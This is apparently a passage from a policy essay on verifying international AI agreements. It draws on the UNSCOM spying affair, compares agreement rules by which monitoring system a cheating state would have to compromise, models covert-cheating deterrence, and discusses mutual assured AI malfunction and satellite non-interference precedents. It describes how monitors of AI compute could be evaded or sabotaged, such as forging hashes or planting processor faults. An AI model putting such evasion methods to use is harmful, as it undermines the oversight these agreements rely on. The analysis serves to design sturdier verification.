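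The operations became public through the press. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described the eavesdropping on units that guarded Saddam Hussein, and that month the American government confirmed it had eavesdropped in cooperation with UNSCOM. Gellman's report on the relays followed in March. It relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the White House and the CIA declined to confirm or deny it. Ekeus doubted the report because the Iraqis regularly took the stations apart and should have found anything that did not belong there. If the report is right, Iraq's own inspections failed to protect it.

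Iraq had already stopped the inspections in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed it, so the revelations of spying did not end them. But the revelations supported Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies, and Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's abolition. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, not experts on loan. Ekeus, Butler and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, feared that the affair would make later arms-control agreements harder to verify. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed its own staff, but Iraq did not let inspectors return until November 2002. The quarrel over sanctions and the bombing would have delayed their return even without the spying.

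Cankaya's design for data centres would catch some tampering of this kind, because the monitored party sees everything that the rival's tap sends out through the fibre. But the hidden function of the relays in Iraq had nothing to do with the pictures they carried. A state that admits a rival's device therefore has to check for extra sensors and unexpected radio signals as well as covert channels in the agreed reports.

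### Which system an attacker would target

The Americans in Iraq wanted to eavesdrop on the country's army, and nobody reported that they changed what the cameras showed. A party to an AI agreement, however, could have reasons to change the monitors' findings. The agreement rule determines whose system it would have to tamper with. The table assumes that each state can make its own system report whatever it likes.

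| Agreement rule | To hide its own breach, a state must control | To have an innocent rival penalised, a state must control |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | Only its own system | The rival's system too |
| Either of two | The rival's system too | Only its own system |
| Two of three | One of the other two systems too | One of the other two systems too |
| A mismatch locks the chip | The rival's processor in its own chips too | Only its own processor in the rival's chips |

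If both systems must agree that a breach has occurred, a state can cheat by making its own system slightly less sensitive, without breaking into its rival's. Framing the rival would be harder, because the state would have to make the rival's own system report a breach, and that system would be among the rival's best guarded equipment.

If either state's system can trigger action, a state that cheats has to keep its rival's system from reporting it. Switching that system off would not work if the agreement treated silence as a warning, and Cankaya points out that the verifying party would notice if its devices stopped sending hashes. The cheat would have to take over the devices and make them send plausible hashes that still matched the stored data when the rival later asked to see that data. But a state that wanted to frame its rival would not have to attack anything, because a false report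 from its own system would be enough.

With three systems and a rule that two must agree, the third party's system is usually the easiest target. Suppose a cheat has a 5% chance of secretly taking over its rival's system and, independently, a 20% chance of taking over the third party's. Under the either-of-two rule, it would succeed 5% of the time. With the third system added, it needs to take over only one of the two, so its chance rises to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). That is still much better than the both-of-two rule, under which the cheat always succeeds. But a state that controlled the third system could also use it to convict its rival. It might not even need to break in, because it could buy the supplier, as happened with Crypto AG.

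If a mismatch locks the equipment, as in flexHEG's paired guard processors, a state can disable its rival's chips without accusing it of anything, by building a processor that gives a wrong answer at a chosen moment. A few wrong answers might pass as accidents. In the earlier example, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 48 accidental locks in ten days, give or take 7. If sabotage doubled that rate, the owner would easily notice the increase but could not tell whether the rival had planted a fault or the parts were wearing out. Locking thousands of chips at once would be obvious sabotage, but by then the training run would have stopped. A saboteur would gain much less under the milder setting, in which the chip withholds its report and keeps running.

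### Cheating that has to stay secret

States that want to keep an agreement alive while breaking it have to hide their violations. Cankaya applies the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell's concept of a covert adversary, who will cheat only if unlikely to be caught. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that an attacker will do anything. A protocol that is secure against a covert adversary only has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, even if cheating remains possible.

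Let p be the chance of being caught, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay if

p × F > G.

If a state would gain 10 from sabotage and face a penalty of 50 if caught, the chance of catching it must exceed 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, to deter it. That is much easier to achieve than perfect security, and random sampling suits the task because one sample that reveals a breach is enough. An attack on a monitor also has to stay hidden for as long as it runs. A 0.1% daily chance of discovery adds up to about 31% over a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). However, Cankaya notes that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica and use only the attacks that work reliably.

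Monitors can detect cheating without being able to prove who did it. Suppose they detect 60% of cheating, but the verifying party can prove blame in only 30% of those cases. The cheat then faces the penalty with probability 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, which is below the 20% needed for deterrence. The expected penalty is 9 against a gain of 10, so cheating is still worthwhile. To deter it, either detection would have to rise to 67%, or the verifying party would have to prove blame in slightly more than a third of detected cases.

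Taking away the state's gain whenever it is caught would also be enough, because cheating would then be worthwhile only when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × F. That lowers the threshold from 20% to 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7%, which is just below the 18% chance of being caught. This supports Daley's argument for acting while a forbidden training run is still going, since nobody can take back a finished model.

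The parties could also attach a small penalty to faults that nobody can explain. In the example, cheating leads to a detected fault without proof of blame 42% of the time. A penalty of 2.4 for each such fault would raise the expected loss from cheating to just above 10. But an honest state would lose the same amount for each innocent fault, and four a year would add up to 9.6, almost as much as the cheat hoped to gain. An extra inspection is therefore better than a fine, because it burdens a state with something to hide more than one with nothing to hide.

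American officials made this kind of calculation in Iraq. They told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought the stakes so high and discovery so unlikely that the risk was worth taking. The story came out within about three years of the relays' installation, so the officials seem to have underestimated p. But F was also small for them, because most of the damage fell on the UN inspectors. An agreement deters sabotage only if the penalty falls on the saboteur. The parties could, for example, suspend a state's right to inspect if its technicians misused their access.

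A penalty smaller than the gain from cheating cannot deter a state that would keep the gain. If cheating is worth 100 and the penalty is 50, the state comes out 50 ahead even if it is certain to be caught. If others could also take the gain away when they caught the state, a chance of detection above about 67% would be enough to deter it. States that expect the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may believe that the gain would exceed the penalty and that others could not take it away.

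### Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to remove that gain. The proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is named after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals disable the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. Because each state knows this, none should try for a monopoly.

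Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation will arise by itself, because no major power would let a rival gain such an advantage. But they want governments to keep it stable by communicating with each other, building data centres away from cities, and learning to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the threat of sabotage depends on knowledge that rivals will not have. Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. A breakthrough could also come too fast for a rival to react, and development across many laboratories is hard to follow. A state could underestimate its rival and lose the race, or overestimate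 it and attack a harmless data centre.

In Arnold's account, uncertainty may also push both sides to strike first, because a state that fears an attack on its own project has a reason to attack its rival's. Nuclear deterrence avoids some of this pressure because a state with missiles hidden in submarines can wait and still retaliate, but a state that waits too long under MAIM may have nothing left to threaten. Arnold adds that the spying needed to follow a rival's progress could help a state steal the technology. He still considers the framework a useful starting point and wants governments to track more indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action.

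Friedman objects that the kill switches in Plan A would tempt each side to strike first or act on a false alarm. The same objection applies to MAIM, which has the further weakness that states don't agree beforehand on what counts as a breach.

Separately built monitors could supply part of what MAIM lacks. A state that could confirm that its rival's chips were running approved models would have less reason to bomb them. The threat of sabotage would give the agreement a penalty that did not need the accused state's consent. Monitoring and the threat of sabotage could be combined only if states would leave each other's monitors alone while planning to attack each other's data centres.

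### The promise to leave satellites alone

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar arrangement for decades. They aimed nuclear missiles at each other but promised not to interfere with the satellites that counted them. They made this promise in two 1972 agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Each side could watch the other with its own "national technical means of verification", provided it respected international law, and neither could interfere with the other's means or impede them through deliberate concealment.

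The texts do not mention satellites, which the United States did not officially admit to using for photography until 1978. Later treaties, including the INF Treaty and New START (which expired in February 2026), repeated the promise. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty extends the promise to the shared monitoring network.

The 1972 negotiators also expected accidents. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set up a commission where the two sides could discuss possible breaches and unintended interference with each other's monitoring. In 1975, intense light from Soviet territory dazzled American early-warning satellites, and press reports suggested that the Soviets had used lasers. The US Defense Department concluded that the light came from fires on gas pipelines. Treating the event as the start of an attack would have been a terrible mistake.

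Neither side gave up the ability to attack satellites. The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon until 1982, and the United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 1985. Their promise restricted how they used such weapons, and it held partly because each had satellites of its own to lose. By this precedent, states could keep the means to sabotage AI projects and still promise to leave monitors alone.

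The comparison with satellites is weaker because network taps and guard processors would be inside the data centres that a rival might want to disable, whereas a satellite is far from the missiles it photographs. A cyberattack on the data centre could easily damage the monitors as well. The owner would also suspect that any device its rival had installed gave that rival a way in. After the UNSCOM affair, according to TIME, critics suggested that American spies had used the commission to collect information for targeting Saddam Hussein. A state that had openly threatened sabotage would face that suspicion from the start.

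The parties could reduce the problem by limiting what monitors can do. In Cankaya's design, the rival receives only hashes, which would be of little use for planning an attack. FlexHEG's licences are more dangerous, because the same mechanism that enforces the rules could shut the chips down. A promise not to interfere is therefore easier to keep with monitors that only report. The agreement could also forbid each state from using its monitoring equipment, or the inspectors who maintain it, for any other purpose. The monitored party could check the equipment, but not what the rival's intelligence agencies did with the addresses and floor plans the inspectors had seen.

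It would still be hard to tell why a monitor had failed. If the monitored party had to stop work whenever its rival's tap failed, the rival could halt the site by breaking its own tap. If the monitored party could carry on regardless, it would gain by breaking the tap. The rival could install two taps from different factories, so that work continued under one while its engineers replaced the other. Suppose each tap failed by accident on 1% of days, independently of the other. Both would then fail on the same day about once in 27 years, so a double failure would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than a single one, unless both taps ran on the same power cable.
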